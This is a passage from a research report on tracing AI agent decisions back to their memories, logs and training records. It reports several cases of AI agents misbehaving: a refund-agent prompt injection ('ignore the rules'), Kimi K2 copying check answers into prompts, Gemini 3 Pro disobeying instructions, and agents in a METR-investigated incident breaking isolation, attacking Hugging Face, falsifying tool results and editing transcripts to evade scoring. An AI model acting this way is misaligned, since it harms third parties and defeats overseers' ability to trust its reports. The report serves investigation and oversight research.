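The corrupted summaries are a weaker test than the name suggests. In the example Zhao and colleagues print, meaningless markers replace a few words, but the advice to look up the exact name when search results are ambiguous is still readable. An agent that followed this advice closely would behave much the same with the original or the corrupted summary. Symbols and unrelated statements are better tests because they leave no advice to follow.

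More generally, these experiments mostly measure success rates, which can hide changes in behaviour. If a summary turns ten failures into successes and ten successes into failures, the success rate stays the same although twenty outcomes changed. Zhao and colleagues found many tasks that agents completed without summaries but failed with them. In one, a customer asks what refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022. With the summaries, the agent mentions in its written reasoning a stored tip against opening an order's details when the total is already visible. It reports the visible total, $2,126.32, and fails. Without the summaries, it opens an order and reports $365.42.

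The judging model marked this second answer as a success, but another example in the paper dates the same order to May 2023, so the answer was probably wrong as well. Still, the tip seems to have changed what the agent did, and a comparison of success rates might not show that change.

### Why summaries might have little effect

Zhao and colleagues propose three reasons why agents ignore summaries. The first is that many summaries are vague or don't fit the task. In the failures they examined, agents drifted towards a task the summary suggested, relied on outdated assumptions about a page, or jumped to conclusions. These cases show that a bad summary can do harm, but they can't explain why agents would ignore summaries, since each time the agent seems to have followed one. Larger models should write better summaries for themselves, but they too were insensitive to changes in their summaries.

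The second is a bias in how models process their input. Zhao and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the agent's next output. The summaries scored low throughout the model, the episodes scored somewhat higher, and the record of the current task dominated the later layers. These scores fit the other results, but they mostly describe the same insensitivity as it appears inside the model. A model that didn't need the summaries would probably produce similar scores.

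The third is that some tasks require nothing beyond what the model learned in training. The two question-answering tests in the table support this, because altering the episodes had little effect there either.

### Ignored or redundant?

The third cause is a reason not to call these agents unfaithful. A capable model may already look up exact names when search results are ambiguous. Removing a summary that recommends this would then change nothing, even if the agent reads the summary and acts on it. The behaviour is overdetermined, as in the kettle example, but here the model's own knowledge takes the place of the second document.

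Deleting a record can't reliably separate these possibilities. Abbas and colleagues removed a passage, measured how much less probable the answer became, and used the drop to distinguish answers that followed the passages from those that didn't. The method scored between 0.54 and 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Replacing the record with one that gives contrary advice is more informative. In the shop's case, an investigator could change the note to "Opened headphones are refundable within thirty days" and compare the usual outcome under three conditions:

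| Without the note | With the original note | With the contrary note | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Refusal | Refund | The agent follows the note |
| Refusal | Refusal | Refund | The agent follows the note, but would have refused without it |
| Refusal | Refusal | Refusal | The agent ignores the note, or rejects the contrary version |
| Refund | Refusal | Refusal | Something other than the note's advice causes the refusal |

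The second row covers the 191 claims on which Qwen2.5-7B abandoned a number it could have produced unaided. Zhao and colleagues' question-answering results could belong in the second or third row, because symbols and unrelated statements don't push the agent towards a different action. The ReasoningBank results seem to fit the fourth row better.

The third row is still ambiguous, since an agent may read a note carefully and decide that it is wrong. A test can avoid this by using details that the agent has no reason to doubt and could not know otherwise, such as an invented code for a returns label. If the agent gives the right code, it must have used the memory. This shows that the agent can use its memory, but not that it does so when the memory contains general advice.

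*Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Srivastava, 2026) uses a similar comparison to choose which memories to give an agent. The method answers a request without a memory, with the memory and with an altered version of it, then scores each answer. It keeps the memory if the original improves on no memory and the altered version does no better than the original. A memory can therefore pass whether changing its wording removes the benefit or leaves it intact. These results have very different explanations, so an investigator should look at all three scores, not only at whether the memory passed. Scoring the answers also requires knowing the correct one. In Srivastava's tests, the method used labels that marked some memories as harmful, so its near-perfect record of rejecting harmful memories is not strong evidence that the comparison works.

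The timing of a memory may also matter. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents*, let agents request stored experience while they worked instead of receiving it at the start or at every step. The agents tended to ask for it when they were less certain what to do next. Withholding the experience at those moments lowered performance, and supplying it at random moments helped much less. Some of the summaries that seemed useless in the earlier experiments may therefore have reached the agent when it didn't need them.

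### Testing a memory before storing it

Comparing answers with and without a memory can also help software decide whether to store that memory. In an example from *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an assistant to suggest a restaurant for dinner with a colleague who doesn't eat meat. The assistant stores the conclusion that the user is a strict vegetarian, and weeks later refuses to recommend a steakhouse for the user's birthday.

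To catch such mistakes, ConMem takes a proposed memory and proceeds as follows:

1. A model writes three future requests. The memory should help with the first and make no difference to the second. The third changes something, such as the person concerned, so that using the memory could do harm.
2. The assistant answers each request with and without the memory.
3. A judge, also a language model, picks the better answer without knowing which one used the memory.
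4. A separate model checks whether the memory caused the difference between the answers.
5. The software adds points for helpful effects, subtracts them for unnecessary or harmful ones, and stores the memory if the total is positive. Another model decides if the total is zero.

The fourth step matters because two answers can differ for reasons unrelated to the memory. Without this step, accuracy fell from 75% to 55% on 1,079 proposed memories that people had labelled as suitable or unsuitable for storage. But the step relies on a model's reading of one pair of answers, whereas repeated runs would measure how much the answers vary when the memory stays the same.

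ConMem's overall accuracy of 75.16% is only slightly better than that of software that stored everything, which would have been right about 72% of the time because about 72% of the memories were suitable. ConMem stored 89% of the suitable memories but rejected only 39% of the unsuitable ones. It did worst on true memories that the assistant might apply in the wrong context, rejecting 4 of 31.

A check like this might have stopped the shop from storing its false note. One test request could have been for a refund on opened headphones after twelve days. The agent would refuse this request with the note and grant it without the note. The judge also receives the conversation behind the memory, so it could have rated the refund as the better response if the transcript mentioned the thirty-day limit. If the transcript recorded only that the customer had opened the headphones and the agent had refused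 a refund, the judge might have made the same mistake as the model that wrote the note.

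## Can the log of an agent's run show what caused its action?

An investigator needs the log of the original run to rerun the shop's agent with an altered note. Real runs may contain dozens of steps, in which case the investigator has to work out which to test.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C provenance vocabulary to AI agents. Its example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which builds a part layer by layer. For each layer, sensors take measurements, a physics model predicts the results of several settings, and another program scores them. An AI agent then chooses a setting, using the scores and its decision about the previous layer. The live link from the sensors was still under development, so the researchers tried their software on a workflow that imitates this one.

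The software records the inputs and outputs of every program in the loop. Whenever the agent calls a language model, it also stores the prompt, the response, the model's name and provider, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is. A developer can then ask:

- which sensor data and experimental setup a decision goes back to;
- which options and scores the agent had for layer 2, and what reasoning it gave;
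- what prompt and response preceded a surprising decision;
- which later decisions used this one;
- where faulty data came from and what it reached.

Such a log is very good for the access test. If it is complete and a sensor reading is not among a decision's ancestors, the reading could not have affected that decision. But a decision can have many ancestors. Each decision uses the one before, so the decision for layer 1,000 descends from all 999 earlier ones, and a print can have thousands of layers. Tracing a faulty decision backwards, which Souza and colleagues describe as a way to find its cause, therefore only narrows down where the cause could be.

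Wang and colleagues are more careful in their survey of agent tracing. They mark the link between a record and a claim as only a candidate when content could have flowed from one to the other but nobody has shown that the record supports the claim.

### Is a replay an explanation?

Makers of logging tools sometimes make stronger claims. Mohamed, the head of Memvid, a company that sells memory software for agents, writes in *How Persistent Memory Enables Explainable AI*, "If behavior can be replayed, it can be explained." In Mohamed's view, people who ask why a system did something want to know what information it had, which constraints applied, what it had already decided and what had changed since last time. If the system's past can't be reconstructed, they can get only a plausible story. Mohamed says ordinary logs of prompts and responses are not enough, because they don't show what information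 was missing or forgotten, but that a company could replay the exact decision if it kept snapshots of the memory, a list of retrieved items and an ordered record of events.

Much of this seems right. The headphones agent never opened the returns policy, and someone who reads only its prompts might not learn that the policy was available. A replay also gives plenty of information about causal history, which is all Lewis requires of an explanation. A shop that had to produce a replay would find it harder to invent a respectable reason for the refusal.

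However, the shop's log looks the same whether the model obeyed the note or ignored it. An exact replay only repeats the run, so to tell the two cases apart, somebody has to stop the replay partway through and change something.

### Redrawing one decision

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents software that does this. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains an instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to grant the refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call is the harmful action, but it carries out a decision the agent made in the previous step.

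To test a step, the software proceeds as follows:

1. It restores the state just before that step, including the agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and all the messages so far.
2. It asks the same model to decide again, which may lead to a different decision.
3. It lets the agent continue to the end of the task.
4. It repeats this many times and counts how often the run ends badly.

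The original run ended badly, so the effect of redrawing step $k$ is

$$\text{effect}_k = 1 - P(\text{bad outcome} \mid \text{step } k \text{ redrawn})$$

The software calculates this for every step, with a confidence interval to allow for chance. The results can mislead. In the refund example, the agent might grant the improper refund in 40% of fresh decisions (an invented figure), no matter how it looked up the order.

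| Step redrawn | Improper refunds in 100 runs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 40 | 0.6 |
| Deciding on the refund | 40 | 0.6 |
| Calling the refund tool | 100 | 0 |
| Writing the confirmation | 100 | 0 |

The lookup appears to matter as much as the decision because the agent continues afresh from the lookup and so makes the decision again. Shah's solution is to pick the latest step whose effect is still clearly different from zero. Here that step is the decision, because nothing the agent does afterwards is likely to prevent the refund.

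This rule identifies the agent's last chance to avoid the failure, which may not be the step where the agent went wrong. Suppose the agent also reviews its work before calling the tool, and the review catches one improper refund in twenty. If an investigator redraws the review 20 times, there is more than a one in three chance that it never catches the mistake, in which case the rule will probably pick the decision. With 2,000 redraws, the review would catch the mistake about 100 times and the rule would pick the review instead, so the verdict depends on the number of redraws.

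Redrawing a decision also doesn't measure the influence of the records behind it. The headphones agent refused in 47 of 50 runs with the false note and in 2 of 50 without it. If its decision were redrawn with the note still in the input, it would refuse again about 94% of the time, so the measured effect would be only 0.06. If the agent always followed the note, the measured effect would be zero.

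Shah's software can also make other changes, such as replacing a tool's result, editing earlier messages or switching to another model. Removing the note this way would immediately reveal its influence. Redrawing finds the points where the agent might have acted differently by chance, but an investigator has to change what the agent read to find a cause that reliably produces an action.

### Two mistakes that cause a failure together

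Sometimes no single step is enough to cause the failure. Suppose the shop's agent wrongly refuses a refund only if it misreads the order date and also skips a later check of that date. On a fresh attempt, it makes each mistake 30% of the time, and the two are independent. An investigator can keep either mistake from the failed run, or both, and redraw the rest:

| Kept from the failed run | Runs that fail |
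|---|---|
| Both mistakes | 100% |
| Only the misread date | 30% |
| Only the skipped check | 30% |
| Neither | 9% |

The investigator has to explain a difference of 91 percentage points in the failure rate between the first row and the last. Redrawing either step while keeping the other mistake lowers the failure rate by 70 points, so the two effects add up to 140 points. If the other step has already been redrawn, each mistake adds only 21 points, for a total of 42.

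The Shapley value, which Data Shapley uses to divide credit among training records, averages over the two orders in which the mistakes could be added:

$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.30 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.30)\big] = 0.455$$

Each mistake gets 0.455, and the two shares add up to 0.91. Shah tested the software on an artificial three-step process with the same probabilities. From sampled runs, the software estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps that mattered and about zero for the third.

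An even split is fair, but a developer can't tell from it what to fix. The kettle's two documents also received equal shares, and removing one changed almost nothing, whereas reliably preventing either of the two mistakes would prevent every failure. The investigator therefore also needs the failure rates for the combinations.

A run of 20 steps has more than a million such combinations, so the software has to sample them. Some will make little sense, such as keeping a refund call for one order after a redrawn lookup has found a different order. Shah checked the method on artificial processes with known answers and demonstrated it on a support agent with simulated tools. These tests don't show how well it works on long, messy runs.

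### Repairing a step

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether correcting a single step would have saved a failed run. For each step, a model proposes three small corrections, and the software works out what would have followed. The step's Causal Responsibility Score is 1 if at least one correction leads to success and 0 otherwise. If several corrections work, the software keeps the one that changes the fewest words.

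The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. The rate was highest for school mathematics (52.4%), where one miscalculation often makes the answer wrong. It was lowest for a set of hard questions that require web searches (21.9%), because the agent had often failed to find the information and a small correction could not supply it.

Unlike redrawing, this approach can find a mistake that the agent makes every time. But a successful correction only shows that better content at that point would have been enough to change the outcome. In the headphones case, adding "opened products are returnable within thirty days" to the result of the order lookup would probably lead the agent to grant the refund, even though nothing was wrong with the lookup.

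The tests may have encouraged such repairs, because the model that proposed them could see the correct answer, though it was told not to use it directly. Hiding the answer lowered the repair rate on the hard web questions by 21 percentage points, from 21.9%, so most of those repairs probably depended on seeing the answer.

A step that had no effect can also appear to have caused a success by chance. If an agent would succeed in 30% of fresh attempts without help, three attempts with useless corrections have a 66% chance of including at least one success ($1 - 0.7^3 \approx 0.66$). Resampling the same step without a correction would show how often the agent succeeds by chance.

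For the web tasks, Bonagiri and colleagues used a model to predict how the altered run would end instead of rerunning the agent. They checked 30 repairs by hand for each of the two sets of web tasks, and about 91% and 86% held up.

The method needs a detailed log in which the agent labels every step and software records which earlier steps each one depends on. Agents working in this format solved 75.0% of the school mathematics problems before repairs. Repairs raised this to 88.1%, which only matched the same model reasoning freely. Requiring a more useful log can therefore change the behaviour that the log is supposed to record.

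Having a model read the log and identify the faulty step would be much simpler. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests this on failed runs by teams of agents. Shah, as well as Bonagiri and colleagues, report that the best method identified the right step only about 14% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but a model that only reads the log still can't test what would have happened if the step had been different.

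### What reruns require

Exact replay is often impossible with models that run on a provider's computers. Providers process requests from many customers in batches, and the size of the batch can affect how the computer rounds its calculations, so the same input may produce different text even at a temperature of zero. Shah's software therefore reports how often the replayed actions match the originals. Replay is exact when the model runs on the investigator's own computer and handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed. Comparing many runs doesn't require exact replay, but the same model must still be available.

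Tools cause a different problem. Rerunning a refund call 100 times could send out 100 refunds, so Shah uses simulated tools and leaves real ones with side effects out of scope. But a simulated tool has to respond to any call the agent makes in the altered run, and the log contains only the responses from the original run. If the agent opens a different order, someone has to supply the contents of the database as they were during the original run.

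The number of reruns also grows with the number of memories. In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the influence of misleading memories on agents that retrieved four at a time. At each decision, they reworded one memory at a time to remove the suspect advice while keeping its harmless facts and structure. They then ran the agent to the end of the task with each version of the memory and compared its next action and the final outcome. Testing all four memories three times each takes 12 altered continuations per decision, plus the unaltered ones.

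These reruns were too slow for an agent with customers waiting, so Pan and colleagues trained a model to predict their results. They also asked leading general-purpose models to rank the memories, using only what was available before the agent acted. Across three tests with the same agent, the best of these models, Claude Opus 5 with a few worked examples, ranked a memory that made a difference above one that didn't 73% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The trained predictor did so 83% to 94% of the time.

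Those figures are less impressive when influential memories are rare. On the hardest test, they made up about 4% of all memories, and the predictor could catch 55% of them if it also flagged 10% of the others. About four in five flagged memories would then be false alarms. The predictor can help an investigator choose which memories to check with reruns, but it can't replace the reruns. The reruns could also miss an influence if two memories contained the same false rule, because Pan and colleagues changed only one memory at a time.

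### Written reasoning as part of the log

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a log can store this text. But the text may not be an accurate record of why the agent acted.

But the reasoning in the log may be incomplete or misleading. The note may have caused a refusal even if the reasoning never mentions it. If the reasoning does mention the note, the model might still have refused without it.

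The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists reading a model's reasoning among the oversight techniques that developers use. It finds that existing techniques largely work well for today's systems, but warns that they depend on features, such as text-based reasoning, that may not last as developers advance these systems.

For now, investigators can use a model's written reasoning to form guesses, which they then need to test. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* discusses two cases in which changing the instructions altered the apparent motive. In the first, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only a certain tool, and disobeyed when the tool was corrupted. This looked like deliberate deception, but the model stopped disobeying once the instructions explained what to do if the tool failed.

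In the second, Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would help an older model solve mathematics problems in general. It often included in the prompt answers copied from the problems it had for checking its work. It stopped when the software made it write down, after each turn, whether it was at risk of doing this. The post attributes the original behaviour to poor judgement. That is plausible, but a model that knew it was cheating might also stop if someone kept asking about it. The reruns are stronger evidence that the behaviour depended on the instructions than that poor judgement caused it.

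### What the records of a real incident established

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the attack using about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged. METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

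The records showed that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators could reconstruct the order of events over several days and trace messages back to the agents that wrote and read them. They looked for the origin of 100 randomly chosen messages and estimated from this sample that well over 95% of the board's activity came from agents whose transcripts they had.

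Most of the transcripts, however, lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and at least 96 contained tool results that the agents had falsified. All the falsified results that METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The records also show that a large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, but METR doesn't know why.

The agents' motives are much less certain. METR had AI models read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and label their apparent reasons, allowing several for each agent. The models labelled 97 agents as interested in how the test was scored, 89 as trying to find solutions or records of other runs, and 21 as trying to help other agents. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding the scoring rather than stealing answers.

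The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model they used for the analysis, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. The same model powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Even if the labels were perfect, the evidence would still be what the agents wrote about their reasons.

The evidence is stronger for one motive. Many agents tried to alter their transcripts because they believed the scorer would read them for signs of cheating, an idea they took from the published paper about the test. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the scoring software alone could not have explained the attempts. Some agents also warned newcomers not to look at improperly obtained answers, which makes sense if they believed the scorer would read the transcripts and could disqualify anyone who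 had seen one.

One way to test this explanation would be to rerun the agents and tell them that nobody would read their transcripts. But METR could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. The transcripts also do not show why agents accepted assignments from one another so readily. One researcher suggested that their training had taught them to collaborate, but the investigation did not cover that question.

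According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. It adds that removing parts of the training data and studying the effect would make an investigation even more thorough.

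## Can a system be built so that every decision leads back to its records?

The investigators in the last section had to reconstruct the behaviour of systems that nobody had designed for tracing. A designer can instead choose a method that bases each decision directly on stored records. The simplest is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores past cases and their outcomes. It compares a new case with the stored ones, finds the few most similar, and chooses the majority outcome among them. The classifier has no weights to train, so a list of these neighbours includes every case counted in the decision.

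### Five borrowers and two measures of distance

Suppose a bank decides on loans this way, using the three nearest neighbours. An applicant earns £40,000 a year and has missed four payments on earlier debts. The bank has records of five past borrowers. To measure each one's distance from the applicant, it converts the difference in missed payments into pounds and adds the difference in income. The table gives the distances, in thousands of pounds, for two conversion rates.

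| Borrower | Income | Missed payments | Outcome | Distance at £1,000 per missed payment | Distance at £10,000 per missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £41,000 | 0 | Repaid | 5 | 41 |
| B | £37,000 | 1 | Repaid | 6 | 33 |
| C | £44,000 | 1 | Repaid | 7 | 34 |
| D | £52,000 | 4 | Defaulted | 12 | 12 |
| E | £30,000 | 3 | Defaulted | 11 | 20 |

For a £1,000 loan, the nearest borrowers are A, B and C. All three repaid, so the bank grants the loan. For a £10,000 loan, the nearest are D, E and B. Two of them defaulted, so the bank refuses.

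Both traces are exact. The bank can also find each record's leave-one-out effect by deleting the record and recounting the votes. At £10,000, deleting either D or E would turn the refusal into an approval. At £1,000, no single deletion would change the result.

Yet the same five records lead to both decisions, so the records alone can't explain why the bank refused him. The decision changes when a missed payment counts for more than £3,000, and no record contains that figure. Someone at the bank chose the conversion rate, and an explanation that leaves it out omits much of the reason for the refusal.

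*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) calls it overly simplistic to treat k-nearest-neighbor classifiers as self-explanatory. It studies two kinds of explanation that refer to the new case's features instead of to past cases. A sufficient reason is a set of those features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of the case, preferably a similar one, that would get a different decision.

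At £10,000, the applicant's four missed payments are enough for a refusal, because D and E remain his two nearest neighbours whatever he earns. With two missed payments, he would have got the loan. These facts are probably more useful to him than the list of neighbours, although neither is about a past borrower.

Lists of neighbours become harder to read when each case has hundreds of features. In an example from Barceló and colleagues, a classifier distinguishes handwritten fours from nines in 784-pixel images. The nearest neighbour of one four is another four. Changing 13 pixels would make the classifier label the image a nine, and those pixels show which parts of the digit mattered.

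The difficulty of computing such explanations also depends on how the classifier measures distance. For a fixed number of neighbours, there is an efficient way to find the smallest change that reverses a decision if the classifier uses straight-line distance, but probably not if it adds up the differences, as the bank does. In practice, general-purpose solvers took less than two minutes on data with hundreds of features and thousands of records, at least for classifiers that use a single neighbour.

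### When the system learns what counts as similar

The loan applicant could at least ask the bank for its conversion rate. Larger systems usually learn their measure of similarity, so there is no single figure to ask for. *Generalization through Memorization* (2019) introduced one such system, a language model called kNN-LM. It stores its training text as a long list of entries, each pairing a passage with the word that came next. As in agent memory, the software measures similarity by comparing lists of numbers, which here come from a trained language model.

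To predict a word, the software finds the stored passages nearest to the current text and lets their next words vote, giving closer passages more weight. As *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?* (2022) explains, it then mixes the result with the ordinary model's own prediction:

$$p(\text{word}) = \lambda\, p_{\text{neighbours}}(\text{word}) + (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{model}}(\text{word})$$

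Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.25, the neighbours give the word "refundable" a probability of 0.8, and the model gives it 0.4. The mixture is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Two fifths of that probability leads back to passages that anyone can read. The rest comes from the model's weights, which also determined which passages counted as near.

A kNN-LM predicts text better than the same model without the neighbours, even when the neighbours come from text the model has already trained on. Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, found three technical reasons for this: the way the system represents its input, its use of an approximate search for neighbours, and a setting that controls how much the closest neighbours outweigh the others. They built some of these insights into an ordinary model, which improved without retrieving anything. The designer of a kNN-LM therefore gains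 a readable source for part of each prediction but must store and search the training text, and the list of sources does not explain why the predictions are good.

Researchers also use nearest neighbours to explain models that make predictions in other ways. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021) describes this approach, which returns the training records closest to a case in a representation the investigator chooses. Influence functions, by contrast, tend to return outliers. The neighbours may be easier to understand, but the model's output didn't come from a vote among them, so they could resemble the case without having influenced the output.

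Case-based reasoning, a much older approach, retrieves a similar past problem and adapts its solution to the new one. The shop's agent does much the same when it retrieves an earlier refund request, except that a language model adapts the solution. In the bank's classifier, every retrieved case is used, because every neighbour votes. A language model can ignore what it retrieves, as many agents seemed to do with their summaries in the experiments described earlier. Using one gives the designer more flexibility but removes the guarantee that a retrieved case contributed to the decision.

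In prototype networks, every decision still leads back to records, but the network learns which cases to use for comparison. A network that recognises birds might compare parts of a photograph, such as a wing or a beak, with typical parts from its training photographs, then add up the similarity scores for each species. These comparisons produce the answer, but people may not see the similarity. In *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues tested two such networks and found a gap between the networks' similarity scores and people's judgements. The explanations they tested also led people to trust wrong predictions.

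Examples can still help people predict what a model will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five explanation methods and found clear benefits in very few cases. In one of those cases, a prototype method helped people predict how a model would respond to an altered input. Together, the two studies suggest that people can learn something about how a model usually behaves from its examples and still miss its mistakes.

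### Are trained networks sums over their examples?

Ordinary neural networks don't keep a list of cases, but Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argues that they work as if they did. A kernel machine compares a query with its training records, using a measure of similarity called a kernel, and adds up the weighted results. The argument follows the model's output for one query $x$ through training:

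1. A training step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the total loss, which is a sum over the training records.
2. The movement of the weights is therefore also a sum, with one part for each record.
3. Each part changes the output for $x$ by an amount that depends on how well two gradients line up, that of the output for $x$ and that of the output for the record.
4. Adding up these changes over the whole run gives the final output as the initial output plus one total per record.

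If the steps are infinitely small, the result is

$$y(x) = b + \sum_i a_i\, K(x, x_i), \qquad K(x, x_i) = \int \nabla y(x) \cdot \nabla y(x_i)\, dt$$

Here $b$ is the output before training, and the integral adds up the agreement between the two gradients over training. The weight $a_i$ is an average of how strongly the loss on record $i$ pushed the model's output for that record up or down. Domingos concludes that a network's weights are a superposition of its training examples, and that this makes the weights much easier to interpret.

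Domingos notes that, unlike in ordinary kernel machines, $a_i$ and $b$ depend on the query. In the bank example, the weight of each borrower's vote would change with the applicant. *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (2021) objects that this dependence can make the result much more complex than a typical kernel machine.

Real training also takes steps of finite size, and Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, found that steps of the usual size introduce significant errors. They derived an exact version for classifiers, which follows the query's gradient continuously within each step while holding the training records' gradients fixed. It requires the weights from every training step, and they computed it for small image classifiers.

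But even an exact sum can be a poor explanation. The one-weight model from earlier in this report, trained on the records 2, 4 and 9, shows why. Its output is just the weight, so every gradient is 1 and the kernel treats all records as equally similar. Suppose training starts at 0 and adds the three losses together, and let training time mean the number of tiny steps multiplied by their size. The prediction soon settles at 5, and the records' terms in the sum are:

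| Training time | Record 2 | Record 4 | Record 9 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −28.3 | −8.3 | 41.7 | 5 |
| 20 | −58.3 | −18.3 | 81.7 | 5 |

The terms keep growing after the prediction has stopped changing, because the records keep pushing the prediction in opposite directions and the sum includes every push. Training without the 9 would lower the prediction by 2 in both rows. But the 9's term is about 42 in the first row and 82 in the second, so it gives almost no information about what would have happened without the record. A language model's sum would have millions of terms, many of which might cancel in the same way.

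Reading the most similar records may not help either. In *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) found that a kernel like Domingos's gave real insight into networks with only two input numbers. They then trained a network to recognise whether the middle of a 64-position row lay between two marked positions. It gave the right answer for all 2,016 possible rows. The kernel gave the highest similarity to pairs of rows that shared exactly one mark, and the researchers found it very hard to work out from this what the network was doing. An investigator would struggle to find even this simple rule by reading a list of similar records.

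Some researchers would rather replace conventional networks. *End of ‘black box’ AI?*, a 2026 Loughborough University press release, describes a prototype that lets people track each stage of its learning. The design uses a "plastic vector field", a mathematical description of how information in the system changes over time. The prototype learned notes and short musical phrases, and identified and stored colours from cartoon images.

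The university acknowledges that the prototype is still relatively simple. Its designers can inspect every part of it, but they have yet to show that it can do anything as complicated as handling a refund request. It might also become harder to understand as it grows. A nearest-neighbour classifier for images is as open to inspection as the bank's, but 784 pixels are much harder for a person to compare than an income and a number of missed payments.

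### Reporting the source of what a model learned

Other designs keep the language model and add a trace. One is DebugLM, the dataset-tagging method of Mo and colleagues described at the start of this report. The researchers count a tag as correct if it names the dataset the test question came from. They did not train another model without that dataset to see whether the answer changed.

Mo and colleagues argue that the tags reflect what the model learned rather than the style of its answers. When they made the model answer with a single letter, its tags stayed accurate, while methods that tried to identify the dataset from the answer alone did very badly. But the tagging model could also read the question, which may have been enough to identify the dataset.

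Other questions required knowledge from two sources. The model produced both correct tags at least once in ten attempts for 99.6% of these questions. With almost no randomness in its output, the figure fell to 82%, because the model often repeated the more likely tag. This scoring doesn't penalise wrong tags that appear alongside the right ones.

Developers can also put a dataset's tag before a prompt to make the model refuse questions related to that dataset. This worked almost every time and rarely affected other questions. It would let a developer respond quickly to a problem, though the model would still retain what it learned from the data.

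A developer who uses DebugLM gets an answer and its likely source without running a second model. But the developer has to add the tags during training, and the model may lose some general ability. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, one model's score fell from 58.6% to 52.1% after tagging, while another's fell only from 70.1% to 68.7%. Mo and colleagues warn that someone could train a model to give false tags.

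### Linking each memory to its evidence

Agent memory is easier to trace in this way because software can store the link outside the model. Joshi (2026), in *Eywa*, describes a memory system that keeps original messages separate from the facts a model extracts from them:

1. The software stores each message unchanged.
2. Fixed rules pick out exact details such as dates, amounts and web addresses.
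3. A language model proposes facts to remember.
4. The software checks that each fact shares enough wording with its source, repeats exact details correctly, concerns someone or something the source mentions, and preserves any negation or uncertainty.
5. It stores the accepted facts with links to the messages behind them.

In one audit, the checks rejected 11 of 132 proposed facts. Joshi states that such a link shows that a source supports a fact, not that the fact is true. If a user says something false or sarcastic, Eywa can show where the resulting memory came from but not whether it is correct.

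The links and stored traces make it much easier to find where an error arose. The system failed on 59 of 500 test questions about past conversations. In 12 cases it had never extracted the necessary fact, in 27 it had failed to retrieve it, and in another 12 it had dropped it before giving the model its input. Seven failures were on questions that required combining several memories. The model had the evidence and failed to use it in only one case.

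Eywa would probably still have accepted the shop's false note, even though the earlier conversation doesn't support such a general rule. "Opened headphones are not refundable" shares most of its words with that conversation, contains no date or amount to check, and preserves the "not". An investigator could follow the link to the conversation and see that the customer had returned the headphones after forty-five days, but somebody would first have to suspect the note. The system must also keep people's original messages, which may be sensitive, so Joshi requires a way to delete them for any user.

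### Linking each memory to what it depends on

A memory can be true when an agent stores it and become false later. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, give the example of an assistant that publishes software. It checks a library called grouse, which uses a model called aspen, which relies on a security key called onyx. All three pass, and the assistant remembers this. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that the onyx key is no longer valid. When the user then asks the assistant to publish grouse, it finds its old record that grouse passed but finds nothing about the key.

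The Tether system stores each verdict with links to the exact versions of everything it depends on. Before the agent sees a verdict, the software follows these links through the entire memory. If anything along the way has failed or has a newer version, the software marks the verdict as unsettled, and the agent usually checks again.

Wang and colleagues tested this in long simulated conversations. With an ordinary memory of separate facts, the agent published 62% of the items that had become invalid because something they depended on had failed. With Tether, it published 0.3% of them and made 37% fewer verification calls than an agent that checked everything. Discarding all stored verdicts after any failure was as safe as Tether but needed 32% more checks.

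The agent never sees the links. When the researchers showed it the records behind each verdict and let it draw its own conclusions, it published 2.6% of the invalid items. With the ordinary memory, the agent's input sometimes included a record of the failure, but the agent still published many items without checking them. Tether is safer because software applies the rule. This also makes the trace more informative, since an investigator can follow the links to find exactly why a verdict became unsettled.

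However, a language model has to write the links, and it can miss some. When users mentioned an item's dependencies in a different session from the one where it was verified, the agent with Tether published 9.4% to 22.1% of the invalid items. It published 1 of the 370 items with a complete chain of links and 40 of the 81 with a missing link. Tether also withdraws some verdicts that are still correct, because a newer version of a component doesn't necessarily invalidate the old one, and each of these withdrawals requires another check.

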